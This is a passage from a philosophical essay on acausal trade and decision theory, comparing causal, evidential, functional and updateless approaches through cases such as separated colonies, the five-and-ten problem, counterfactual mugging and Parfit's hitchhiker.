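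There would be little to gain from that kind of trade in any case. If modal realism is true, the complete system of worlds already contains every possible forest. Its contents could not be otherwise, and a modal realist knows in outline what they are. Learning what one colony does therefore can't change her estimate of how many forests there are, if such a number makes sense at all. The objection about fixed totals succeeds here because the total is known as well as fixed, whereas the two colonies don't know their total.

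Cresswell has a different reply to Adams, which doesn't require anyone to care less about others. For a modal realist, "my counterpart in another world saves the child" means only that I might have saved the child. That possibility is part of what makes me blameworthy for letting her drown, not an excuse for it, since nobody could blame me if I had been unable to save her.

Cresswell's reply works only if other worlds are mere possibilities. Cresswell accepts that the moral argument would have force if the worlds were disconnected parts of actual reality. A believer in many worlds thinks both other quantum branches and distant colonies are actual, so she can't use this reply to dismiss what happens in either.

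### Saving a child when someone else does the opposite

Mark Heller, who defends Adams's argument, described a case, quoted by Cresswell, in which both rescuers are actual. Roz, on Earth, can save a drowning child, and Lisa, on a distant planet, can save another. The two women are in identical mental states before they choose. Each woman's choice first appears as the spin of an electron in her brain, and the laws of nature guarantee that the two electrons will have opposite spins, so exactly one of the women will save the child in front of her. Heller thinks it is unclear whether Roz is obliged to save the child in front of her, and he thinks modal realism puts all of us in her position.

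Hill argues that this is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the replica does the opposite of what the chooser does. Count each child saved as 1. Let *p* now be the probability that Lisa saves her child if Roz saves hers, and *q* the probability that Lisa does so if Roz does not. The evidential values are then

V(save) = 1 + p

V(don't save) = q

With *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, saving the child and not saving it are both worth 1, so a Roz who follows EDT and cares only about how many children survive is indifferent. For a causal reasoner, Lisa saves her child with some probability *s* whatever Roz does, so saving is worth 1 + *s*, not saving is worth *s*, and Roz should save the child.

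Hill points out that Lewis could therefore have answered Adams by applying his own view of Newcomb's problem. On that view, a modal realist who wanted to maximize the total good everywhere would still have reason to save a child, because she would add one survivor whatever her counterpart did. Hill does not say whether Lewis was right about Newcomb's problem, but thinks the indifference objection is serious if he was wrong.

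The causal approach gives Roz a reason to save the child but takes away the colonies' reason to trade. EDT lets the colonies trade, but it has the uncomfortable implication that Roz should be indifferent to saving the child. The difference between the two evidential values is 1 + *p* − *q*, which is zero only if the two women are certain to act in opposite ways. Otherwise, EDT also gives Roz some reason to save the child. Nobody has grounds to think that people on distant planets always do the opposite of what we do, and Heller had to invent linked electrons to guarantee that they would.

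Heller answers the causal approach by arguing that what matters is whether a result is inevitable given one's act, not whether the act causes it. Hill compares this to another of Leslie's cases, in which a traveller comes to what looks like a huge mirror and finds that the figure in it is a real person, because the universe is deterministic and its two halves are symmetrical. Leslie thinks the traveller can get a bird killed in the other half just by throwing a stone at the corresponding bird in his own. Leslie considers this as good as causation for getting things done, which Lewis would have denied.

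Hill's defence of the causal answer also has to deal with impossible suppositions. It requires that Roz's counterpart in modal realism, whether she saves a child or lets one die, would have done the same whatever Roz did. But if the system of worlds could not have been different, no possible world represents Roz alone acting otherwise. Hill therefore uses impossible worlds, ranking them first by how badly they violate logic and then by how badly they violate the laws of metaphysics. If the counterpart's act varied with Roz's without any causal link, that would violate Lewis's principle that distinct things have no necessary connections to each other. Hill concludes that the worlds in which the counterpart's act stays the same are closer.

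So functional decision theory is not the only theory that has to reason about what would follow from an impossibility. Hill at least offers a rule for doing so. But the rule excludes non-causal connections between separate acts from the start, and a defender of functional decision theory will want an argument for excluding them.

### Choosing when every result happens

A believer in many worlds faces a related puzzle about ordinary choices. Suppose someone offers her a bet on a quantum measurement. After the measurement, she will have two successors, who each see a different result. She cannot ask which result will happen, because both will.

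The physicist David Deutsch argued that a rational agent should weigh her successors' interests by the shares of their branches, as though the shares were probabilities. The philosopher David Wallace clarified and extended the argument, but holds that decision theory applies to such a choice only if the agent can be uncertain about what she will see. Greaves, in *Understanding Deutsch’s Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, denies that she can be uncertain in this way, but argues that she doesn't need to be, because a principle of rationality that tells her how to choose will do everything that probability was supposed to do.

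Suppose one result has a share of 0.8 and the other 0.2. Bet A pays 10 units if the first result occurs and nothing otherwise, while Bet B pays 6 either way. By Deutsch's rule, A is worth 8 and B is worth 6, so an agent should take A, although she knows that one of her successors will get nothing.

To choose, she compares two complete branching futures. In one, her successors receive 10 and 0, and in the other they receive 6 each. Both results of the measurement occur in each future, so she doesn't treat them as alternatives to each other. Defenders of acausal trade use this comparison to answer the objection about fixed totals, and anyone who accepts many worlds needs a similar one just to place a bet.

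Deutsch's rule doesn't show that a bettor can trade with other branches. Both of her successors lie in the future of her act, and her bet causes what each of them receives. She can't influence branches that split off before she chose, so a causal reasoner can use the rule and still give up nothing for them.

If the colonies are in different branches, they also have to decide how much each branch counts. Suppose that they extend Deutsch's weighting to branches outside their own future, a further step that his argument about successors doesn't cover. Let m₁ be the share of the first colony's branch and m₂ the share of the second's. Giving now costs the first colony m₁ × 1 unit, and receiving is worth m₂ × 3. An evidential reasoner in the first colony therefore gives only if

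p − q > m₁ / (3m₂)

With equal shares, the threshold is 1/3. If the first colony's branch has twice the share of the second's, the threshold rises to 2/3. If it has at least three times the share, the first colony has no reason to give even if the correlation is perfect. The second colony's threshold is m₂ / (3m₁), so with these payoffs both colonies can have reason to give only if neither branch has three or more times the share of the other. A colony in a branch with a small share could try to compensate by offering more.

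### Shared reasoning and quantum coins

Whether a choice in one branch is evidence about a choice in another depends on how each choice is made. Suppose that centuries ago a quantum event produced two branches of equal weight, causing a group of settlers to land in a different place in each. Their descendants came to value old forest in one branch and song in the other, but both groups still deliberate in the same way.

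They consider whether to give, and the same reasoning leads both to the same conclusion. Neither colony knows beforehand what that conclusion will be, and each thinks "give" and "keep" equally likely. In each colony there is also a probability *e* that some quantum accident overturns the conclusion at the last moment. (On the many-worlds reading, *e* is the share of the colony's later branches in which this happens.) The colonies act alike if both carry out the conclusion or if accidents overturn it in both. So

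p = (1 − e)² + e²

q = 2e(1 − e)

p − q = (1 − 2e)²

With no accidents, the gap is 1, and the colonies are effectively twins. If accidents overturn one decision in ten, *p* is 0.82 and *q* is 0.18, the same as for the two colonies that don't know how their founders raised them. The gap stays above 1/3 as long as *e* is less than about 0.21.

The colonies' reasoning needs to settle what they do only in most branches, not all of them. This answers the worry that quantum mechanics makes it impossible to predict a human decision perfectly, even from complete knowledge of the person's initial state. How often random quantum events change human decisions is an empirical question, and the answer limits how much a person's choice can reveal about what similar people choose in other branches.

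When *e* is 0.5, each colony in effect tosses its own quantum coin, so *p* and *q* are both 0.5 however alike the colonies are. A colony whose coin comes up "give" learns nothing about how the other's coin landed. It would do better by its own values to ignore the coin and keep, if it could do so without the other colony doing the same.

The decision to toss a coin may itself come from shared reasoning. If both colonies are certain to settle on the same policy, each can expect 2 from giving, 0 from keeping, and 1 from tossing, because tossing makes all four outcomes equally likely. An evidential reasoner would therefore give without tossing.

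A single quantum coin can also make the fixed-total objection correct. Suppose there is now nobody on another planet to consider, and Roz lets such a coin decide whether she rows out to the drowning child. The child lives in branches with half the total share and drowns in the rest. Once the coin has landed, Roz knows about this split whichever result she sees, so finding that she has rowed out doesn't change her estimate of the total. But before tossing the coin, she could have decided to row out regardless, and the child would then have lived in nearly all the branches.

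## Reasoning about options that will not be taken

Believers in many worlds think that other branches are real. In ordinary deliberation only one branch is real, but people still reason about the others. Someone who takes the train to work may first have considered the bus, and thought about the traffic on a journey she never makes. Some defenders of acausal trade argue that reasoning about an unreachable partner is no more problematic than this. Their argument, the parity reply, has three premises:

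1. Anyone who deliberates compares several acts, and all but one of them will never happen.
2. The branches in which she performs those other acts have no causal contact with the actual one.
3. Her reasoning about those branches can still be sound.

Therefore, lack of causal contact cannot by itself make reasoning about a trading partner incoherent.

Someone choosing between a train and a bus can reason sensibly about both trips, even though they will have no causal contact with the trip they don't take. Lack of contact is therefore not enough to make reasoning incoherent. This removes one reason for calling acausal trade incoherent, but there may be others.

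A critic may object that the commuter is thinking about actual buses and roads, which she knows from earlier journeys. That is fair, but the first colony can describe its reasoning in the same way. It uses what it knows about its settlers, its founders and the laws of physics to work out what another colony would do. Neither the commuter nor the colony needs a signal from the thing it is reasoning about.

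### Choosing when only one future is possible

A fatalist would reject premise 3. The fatalist thinks that if the laws of nature already settle what someone will do, there is no point in her reasoning about anything else. In his 2009 talk, Drescher answered by imagining a computer program that simulates a world. The program specifies how the world begins and how each moment leads to the next, leaving nothing to chance. An agent in this world has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It prefers the fruit, so it moves right.

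The program guaranteed that the agent would move right, so moving left was never physically possible. But the agent is correct that it would fall if it moved left, and working this out is part of why it doesn't. If the programmer swapped the fruit and the cliff, the same procedure would send the agent left. The agent's evaluation is therefore one of the steps by which the program determines its action.

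An agent that chooses this way will do better than one that moves at random, or one that does nothing on the grounds that the future cannot be altered. In *Good and Real*, Drescher compares choosing to the turning of a motor. A motor exerts force even though its turning was predetermined, and predetermination likewise doesn't show that an agent makes no choice.

One commenter on the talk thought Drescher was wrong even to call the agent's act inalterable. In a deterministic world, the laws and the earlier state of the world together entail that the agent moves right. That doesn't make moving left impossible in itself, and one can coherently suppose it by letting either the laws or the earlier state be different.

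Some philosophers argue that a deliberator must regard her options as open. If "open" means that nothing has yet determined which option she will take, then a determinist who deliberates contradicts herself. Caruso (2020) rejects this argument in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, and defends the compatibility of deliberation and determinism even for someone who believes that deterministic manipulation will produce whatever she does. A weaker kind of openness seems to be enough for deliberation: she doesn't yet know which act she will perform, and she would perform either if she decided to.

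Drescher thought that fatalists and people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem make the same mistake, because both think it futile to act for the sake of something they cannot change. But in his simulated world, the agent's movement causes it to get the fruit, even though the agent cannot change the future from what it was always going to be. The example therefore shows that an agent can sensibly act for the sake of a result it cannot change, but leaves open whether this is still true when the act doesn't cause the result.

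### What stays fixed when the act varies

When the simulated agent compares turning left with turning right, it varies only its own movement and whatever that movement would cause, so the cliff stays where it is. If the agent imagined the cliff moving aside whenever it turned left, it would soon fall off. When the first colony considers an acausal trade, it also varies the second colony's act, which its own act doesn't cause. The parity reply justifies comparing acts that will never happen, but it doesn't justify varying the partner's act along with one's own.

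This difference is easy to miss because everyday conditionals about other people often depend on someone observing something. The historian can say, "If I put this apple out, they will donate," because the ancient civilization's descendants may come and look. If they can't, she has the same problem as the first colony.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, examined how people ordinarily decide what to hold fixed. In one example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If we hold the quarrel fixed, Jack would refuse if Jim asked him for help today. But Jim is too proud to ask after such a quarrel. If we hold his pride fixed instead, then for him to ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him.

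We can conclude that Jack would help only by backtracking, which means reasoning from Jim's asking back to its causes. Lewis allowed that such reasoning can be correct, because he thought that conditionals about what did not happen are vague and that context determines how to read them. When someone offers a backtracking argument, cooperative listeners adopt a reading on which it can be correct. They soon return to the standard reading, on which yesterday's quarrel happened whatever Jim does today.

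The settler's backtracking conditional about her founders can therefore be true in a suitable context, but Lewis didn't think she should rely on it when choosing.

The standard reading follows from the ranking of possible worlds that Hill later applied to Roz. Lewis worked out this ranking from cases such as the following. Suppose that President Nixon never pressed the nuclear button, in a deterministic world where the button works perfectly. We want to know what would have happened if he had pressed it. Lewis compared four kinds of world:

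- A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, in violation of the laws of nature. He presses the button, events then follow the laws, and there is a nuclear war.
- Nixon presses the button without any violation of the laws, so history before that moment is different too, however far back one goes.
- The same neurons fire and Nixon presses the button, but another tiny violation stops the signal. There is no war, but his fingerprint stays on the button and the wire is slightly warm.
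- The same neurons fire and Nixon presses the button, but a great many violations prevent the war and erase every trace of what he did. Later history is exactly as it actually was.

We think there would have been a nuclear war, so Lewis chose priorities that make the world with the war the closest to ours. Under these priorities, approximate resemblance to the actual world counts for little or nothing, even in matters as important as whether there is a nuclear war.

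Lewis chose his ranking of similarities between possible worlds to fit the judgments people already make about counterfactuals. He claimed only that the past is independent of the present in everyday cases, and allowed that this might fail in a time machine or at the edge of a black hole. Few everyday judgments concern agents who know that a distant copy is deliberating just as they are, so the ranking is weak evidence about what such agents should hold fixed.

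Lewis also had a practical reason for excluding most backtracking. In a deterministic world, acting differently without violating the laws of nature requires a different past, and the differences may not get smaller as one goes further back. We know far too little to say what such a world would contain. If the first colony supposes that its whole past was different, it can't assume that the second colony exists.

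To use backtracking in a trade, the colony would have to trace its decision back to the source it shares with its partner's decision, and stop there. People stop partway in ordinary conversation, as when we trace Jim's request back to the absence of a quarrel and no further. But the colony needs a reason to stop at the shared source.

In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) considers what would have been true if someone in a deterministic world had chosen differently. It seems that no law of nature would have been violated and that the universe would have begun in the same way. Standard theories of counterfactuals have to reject at least one of these claims, and rejecting either causes trouble for causal decision theory. Gallow outlines a theory that keeps both.

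Others dispute Lewis's treatment of time. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, offers an account that allows conditionals about earlier and later times together, such as "If Adlai Stevenson had been President in 1953, he would have won the 1952 election, and the Vietnam War would not have escalated in the 1960s." Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that Lewis's analysis fails to make the past independent of the present in many ordinary cases, because of how irreversible physical processes behave.

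So a causal reasoner has no simple, settled account of what it means to vary an act and hold everything else fixed. The disputes over this are mostly about how to explain conditionals that people already accept. Nobody needs a theory of conditionals to know that the simulated agent would fall if it moved left. But people who agree on all the facts about the two colonies still disagree about whether the second would give if the first did.

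### An agent that takes five dollars instead of ten

Even a choice between two sums of money can go wrong if an agent knows enough about itself. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. In the informal version given in *5 and 10*, the agent knows that it always chooses the larger sum. It infers that if it chose the $5, then $5 would have to be more than $10, and concludes that it should choose the $5.

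Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how a program could end up taking the $5 by valid logic. The agent knows its own code and the code of its world. It works as follows:

1. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "If I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5.
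3. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

An agent can take $5 or $10, and it receives whichever amount it takes. If it searches for proofs for long enough, it always takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no proof in favor of the $5 and so to take the $10.

This happens because, in the logic the agent uses, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Let P be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." The argument then goes as follows:

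1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent will find it and take the $5, since 5 is greater than 0.
2. It then gets $5, as P states. It doesn't take the $10, so "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is also true.
3. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true. The agent can prove this by examining its own code.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that anyone who can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
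5. So the agent can prove P, and it takes the $5.

With □ standing for "it is provable that", Löb's theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that it gets nothing if it takes the $10, but that statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the logic contains no mistake.

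One diagnosis is that the agent uses the wrong kind of "if". A choice should depend on what would happen, and the agent would get $10 if it took the $10. On Lewis's theory, a false "if" clause isn't enough to make a conditional about what would happen informative. But the agent still needs a way to work out which of these conditionals are true. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the answer is easy for us because we see the problem from outside and have already separated the agent from the rest of its world. The agent has to make this separation from inside.

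Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. If an agent is certain that it will take the $10, its probability of taking the $5 is zero, so calculating what to expect if it takes the $5 means dividing zero by zero. Likewise, a colony that was certain it would give could not calculate *q*, the probability that the other colony gives if the first keeps.

An agent that is slightly uncertain about what it will do can calculate the expected value of an option it will not take, but the answer may still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent therefore expects that if it went right, it would be insane and things would go badly, which is a poor reason for always going left.

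The colonies can run into the same problem. Take the colonies in different quantum branches that deliberate in the same way, where accidents overturn a colony's conclusion with probability *e*. Let *r* be the probability that their shared reasoning favors keeping. Then

q = e(1 − e) / [r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e]

If *e* is 0.1 and the reasoning is equally likely to favor giving or keeping, *q* is 0.18 and *p* is 0.82, as before. But if the first colony is already 99 per cent sure that the reasoning will favor giving, *q* rises to 0.83 and *p* to 0.90, a gap of only 0.07. This is because the most likely explanation for its keeping would be an accident, which is no evidence of an accident in the other colony. An evidential reasoner needs a gap of more than 1/3 to give, so this colony keeps. But once it sees that its reasoning leads to keeping, it can no longer be 99 per cent sure that the reasoning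 favors giving.

An agent can sometimes avoid these problems by experimenting. Demski and Garrabrant discuss epsilon-exploration, in which the agent occasionally performs each act at a moment it cannot predict. In repeated five-and-ten problems, the agent could learn that taking the $10 is better.

But doing something unpredictably may have different results from doing it as a matter of course. In their example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The applicant might gain from a random theft, because the interviewer may not foresee it, but wouldn't get the job if they were the kind of person who steals. Similarly, a colony that gave at random would not be testing what happens when shared reasoning leads both colonies to give. A separated colony couldn't learn from such experiments anyway, because it never finds out what its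 partner did.

*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* starts from another criticism of the agent's reasoning, which is that the agent treats its own choice of an act as evidence that the act is best. An act can be the right choice in the circumstances where the agent imagines choosing it and still not be a good act, so the agent needs to evaluate the act without relying on that evidence.

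Causal decision theory offers one way to reason about options that will not be taken. If the agent treats taking the $10 as an intervention, it correctly concludes that it would get $10. But when a colony treats its own act as an intervention, it holds its partner's act fixed and finds no reason to trade. So although ordinary deliberation and acausal trade share some difficulties, a remedy that works for ordinary deliberation may rule out the trade.

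### A partner in a branch that did not happen

So far we have assumed that the partner exists. The parity reply seems to support a stronger claim, since the commuter can reason about a bus journey that never takes place. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which someone must decide whether to give something up for the sake of a branch that never occurs.

An honest predictor called Omega tells a woman that it has tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She hadn't heard of the offer before the toss, so she couldn't commit to paying in advance. Omega will never return, and paying brings her no other benefit.

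Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

The policy of refusing is worth nothing. But now that the coin has come up tails, paying just costs her $100.

A causal reasoner refuses because paying has no good effects. An evidential reasoner who has taken the result of the toss into account refuses too. If the woman pays, that is evidence that Omega would have rewarded her on heads, but she knows the coin came up tails. Even if Omega predicts perfectly, the probability that she has won $10,000 is zero whether or not she pays.

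To justify paying, she has to choose updatelessly, which means choosing the policy that looked best before she learned which situation she is in, and keeping to it afterwards. An updateless agent can still act differently in different situations, since a policy can specify one act for heads and another for tails. But it doesn't abandon the policy after learning that the coin came up tails.

Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has a similar structure. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the larger box only if it predicts that the chooser, on seeing the money there, would leave the $1,000 in the other box. Once the chooser sees the million, nothing she does can remove it. Drescher thinks she should still leave the $1,000, since people who would take both boxes never see the million. An updateless agent would also leave it. This recommendation is easier to accept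 than the one in Nesov's case because the agent who follows it receives the million.

Defenders of paying in Nesov's case ask us to imagine that the coin had come up heads. Omega tells the woman that it would have given her $10,000, but that she refused to pay $100 when it simulated asking her. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays. Since heads and tails were equally likely, she has reason to want to be that sort of person, and that sort of person pays when asked.

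A critic can accept that it would have been good to be someone who pays Omega without accepting that it is good to pay now. If Omega gave $10,000 to everyone who believed that the Earth was flat, people would have reason to want that belief, but the reward would not be evidence for it. Defenders can answer that Omega rewards people for what they would do, not for what they believe, so wanting to be someone who pays is closely connected to paying. They still have to explain why that connection should matter once the reward is no longer available.

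One defender changed the case so that Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the person $10,000 if she would also have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays gains $9,900, and someone who always refuses gains nothing. This is a good reason to pay in the changed case, but it may not carry over to Nesov's. In the changed case, if she knows that she would make the same decision after either result, paying is evidence that she is about to receive $10,000, so an evidential reasoner can pay for the sake of actual money.

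Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game that they regard as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice receives a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability, *b*, that her card is high, and Alice loses *b*² dollars. Bob does best by stating what he believes, and he is good at working out how Alice reasons.

If Alice has a low card and shows it, *b*, Bob's probability that her card is high, is 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that any hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has one. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, *b* is always 0.5 and she always loses 25 cents. Hiding a low card therefore costs her 25 cents, but the policy of hiding it reduces her loss when her card is high. The game makes updateless choice seem less strange, because being able to keep secrets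 is useful even to people who never meet an Omega.

In another comparison, a friend spends $100 on a lottery ticket for someone who is away. Only two tickets remain, and one wins $10,000, so the ticket has an expected value of $5,000 when he buys it. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Many people would pay him, but they have a friendship to protect and may want him to take similar chances for them again, whereas paying Omega brings no such future benefit.

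Opponents of paying argue that the expected gain of $4,950 is out of date. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the calculation's two probabilities of 0.5 come from, since the coin has landed before the person hears the offer. They were the right probabilities before the toss, or for someone who had not learned the result. An opponent who cares only about what might still be true, given what she knows, gives no weight to the $10,000 she would have received on heads. Her values seem consistent, and the calculation gives her no reason to change them.

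Another objection introduces a second predictor, called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega and nothing to people who would pay. Suppose that before either predictor appears, the woman thinks she will meet No-mega with probability *n* and Omega otherwise. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *n*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *n*, so paying is better only if *n* is less than about 0.33.

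Defenders reply that she has met Omega and has no reason to think that No-mega exists. But this reply relies on something she learned. An opponent will ask why she may use the fact that Omega appeared but not the fact that the coin came up tails. Updateless choice therefore depends on the point from which she evaluates her policy. If she evaluates it from a time before she had any evidence about Omega, she has to weigh every predictor she might have met. She could instead start just before the toss, but then she needs a reason for choosing that moment. Someone who backtracks has a similar problem, because she has to decide how much of the past to vary.

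The stakes also affect how convincing the argument is. One commenter on Nesov's post imagined a case in which Omega would have revealed an enormously valuable secret if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, and Omega asks the person to murder fifteen people. Another answered that someone who seems to face such a choice is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. This is a good reason not to act on the argument in practice, but it doesn't settle what someone should do if she knows the offer is genuine.

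Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all quantum branches. If it were a quantum coin and many worlds were true, half of the branches, by weight, would contain a version of the woman who could receive $10,000. The $4,950 would then be the average of what her successors actually receive. An evidential reasoner who cared about all of them equally could pay for their sake, even after seeing tails. With Nesov's coin, almost no branches contain a version of her who would benefit.

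Whether the other party exists also matters for the colonies. A second colony beyond the event horizon may really be preserving a forest that the first colony values. But the colony that the settlers would have founded if they had turned back doesn't exist, so it has no forest to preserve. The first colony's only reason to give anything in a trade with it is that the policy would have looked good before the settlers made their choice.

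According to Demski and Garrabrant, updateless decision theory works well only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise, but real agents keep thinking of new possibilities. If nobody could have conceived of a particular trading partner before the settlers left, there may be no fact about which policy toward that partner would have looked best at the time.

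## Agreements that outlast contact between the parties

An updateless agent has to decide which earlier moment to evaluate its policy from. For two colonies that made an agreement while they were still in contact, the obvious candidate is the moment they agreed. Suppose their settlers met before departure and agreed that each colony would give. The colonies have since passed beyond each other's event horizon, and neither has given anything yet. Each must now decide whether to give, knowing that the other will never find out.

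In the terms of *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, the colonies' trade had an initiation but will never have a verification. It still counts as "fully" acausal under the definition in *“Fully” acausal trade*, which depends only on whether the parties' futures interact. As before, a colony loses 1 unit by giving and gains 3 if the other gives.

### What each theory recommends after separation

A colony that follows CDT keeps. The agreement may make it more confident that the other colony will give, but keeping is still worth 1 unit more than giving, however confident it is. This assumes that the settlers don't mind breaking their word.

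A colony that follows EDT gives if its own giving is strong enough evidence that the other colony gives too, which requires a gap of more than 1/3 between *p* and *q*. The agreement can widen that gap because both colonies now face the same question of whether to honour a promise that nobody can enforce. If they deliberate alike, one colony's answer is evidence of the other's.

But the settlers may also have learned that their partners are trustworthy, which can narrow the gap. Suppose the other colony gives with probability 0.95 if this one gives and 0.75 if this one keeps. Giving is then worth 1.85 and keeping 2.25, so an evidential reasoner breaks the agreement.

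An updateless colony asks which policy looked best when the agreement was made. The answer depends on how well each colony could judge the other. Suppose that before parting each examines the other to find out whether its policy is to honour the agreement or to break it. Each judgment is correct with probability α, independently of the other. A colony that honours agreements gives only if it judged that its partner honours them too. Against a partner of this kind,

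value of honouring = 3α − α = 2α

value of breaking = 3(1 − α)

Honouring the agreement is better than breaking it if α is greater than 0.6. If α is 0.9, honouring is worth 1.8 and breaking is worth 0.3. An updateless colony that judged its partner favourably therefore gives after separation, even though this can no longer affect what the partner thinks of it.

The colonies' calculation relies only on ordinary causation. While they are in contact, each colony's policy affects the other's judgment, so a causal reasoner choosing a policy then would make the same calculation. *Acausal Trade* describes acausal trade as a special case of updateless decision theory, or of a variant such as FDT. These theories differ from causal decision theory on whether the calculation still matters once contact has ended.

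### Binding oneself before departure

A colony that follows causal decision theory (CDT) can foresee that it will keep its resources after separation, and its partner can foresee this too. If both follow CDT, each expects a payoff of 0. They can do better by making binding commitments while each can still see what the other does. For example, each could build a sealed store that no settler can tamper with and that releases its resources on a fixed date.

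A colony that bound itself unconditionally would gain nothing, because its partner could keep and get 3 instead of 2. So each colony should bind itself only if the other does the same. If each store works with probability *h*, the arrangement is worth 3*h* − *h* = 2*h* to each colony. Even an unreliable store is worth building if it uses less than 2*h*.

Each colony would gain by building a store that only looked sound. If the partner's store works with probability 0.9, a colony whose own store is equally reliable has an expected payoff of 1.8, while a colony whose store works with probability 0.1 has an expected payoff of 2.6. The arrangement therefore depends on careful inspection before departure. Light that arrives later can show only how the store looked before contact ended, so it can't confirm that the store opened on the agreed date.

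Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though bound. Binding takes foresight and may use up resources, and an FDT agent can do without it. They also object that CDT doesn't endorse its own use, because a CDT agent should, if it can, change itself to stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in Newcomb-like dilemmas already under way. A colony that changed itself this way would honour agreements with partners who examined it after the change and break agreements with those who examined it before.

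Some causal decision theorists accept this result and hold that such inconsistency over time can be rational. They can point out that binding oneself where a partner can see it changes what the partner does, whereas giving after separation doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion also requires assuming that a good reason for adopting a policy remains a reason for each act the policy requires, even when the act no longer brings about what made the policy attractive. The dispute is mainly about this assumption, and an earlier agreement doesn't settle it.

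An updateless colony has to keep making decisions the same way, though it needs no sealed store. One proposal for coordinating distant colonies is for each to carry copies or simulations of the other's leaders, or for both to adopt a fixed constitution. The copies become misleading if the leaders' values drift. Colonies that stay within reach can update the copies periodically, but colonies beyond each other's horizons would have to freeze the relevant values and procedures permanently.

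Suppose that with probability *d* the second colony still deliberates as it did at parting, in which case *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2. Otherwise it gives with some fixed probability, whatever the first colony does. The evidential gap is then 0.7*d*, which exceeds 1/3 only if *d* is above about 0.48. With a 1 per cent chance of drifting in each century, *d* falls below that level after about 7,400 years. An agreement to give soon after separation could hold at this rate of drift, but one meant to last billions of years could not.

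### Parfit's hitchhiker

The best-known case of keeping an agreement after the other party can no longer respond is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

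Once the agent is in the city, she gains nothing by paying, so CDT recommends refusing. EDT does too, because she already knows she has been rescued, and learning that she had paid would only be bad news. If she can foresee this, she can't honestly say in the desert that she will pay, and the driver probably leaves her there.

Someone who would pay has an expected loss of

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

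Someone who would refuse to pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. The policy of paying has a lower expected loss even if the driver's judgment is only slightly better than a coin toss. FDT and updateless choice both recommend paying.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that paying the driver has the same structure as leaving the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, yet some philosophers would pay the driver and still take both boxes. One explanation they suggest is that refusing to pay betrays someone who saved your life. If so, the intuition that one should pay may be moral, and it gives less support to any theory of rational choice.

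The driver acts first, and the hitchhiker knows it, whereas the colonies act at about the same time and out of each other's sight, so neither knows whether the other has given. This difference matters most to an evidential reasoner. The hitchhiker already knows she was rescued, so her payment can't be evidence of it, but a colony's giving can still be evidence that its partner gives.

A colony that follows EDT may therefore be better off not knowing what its partner did. Suppose that the second colony acts just before contact ends, and that light from its act will reach the first colony before the first has to choose. If the first colony looks, it will keep rather than give, whatever it sees. With the main example's figures, it should then expect the second colony to give with probability 0.2, so looking is worth 0.6, while not looking and then giving is worth 1.7. The first colony would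 accept a loss of up to 1.1 units to avoid finding out. Yudkowsky and Soares criticize EDT on similar grounds in the case of the transparent boxes, where an agent following it would pay for a blindfold.

Carrying out an agreement where the other party can't see also removes a safeguard. The driver refuses to help people she thinks are lying, so a hitchhiker who wouldn't pay her afterward is usually left behind. The colonies have this protection only if they examined each other before they parted.

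### Freddy and the predictor

One defender of acausal trade adds your friend Freddy to Newcomb's problem. The predictor also gives Freddy $1,000 if it predicts that you will take only one box, and nothing if it predicts you will take both. It pays him while you are all still in contact, but his planet crosses the cosmological horizon before you choose. The defender asks why you shouldn't be allowed to care about Freddy's welfare.

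You can still care about him, just as the first colony can value a forest beyond its horizon. The harder question is whether caring about him gives you a reason to take one box. To isolate this question, suppose that the opaque box is always empty, that taking one box means giving up $100, and that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Let *w* be how much you value a dollar for Freddy compared with a dollar for yourself. Taking one box raises the probability that he received the $1,000 from 0.01 to 0.99, so it is better by the evidential method if

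$1,000 × 0.98 × w > $100

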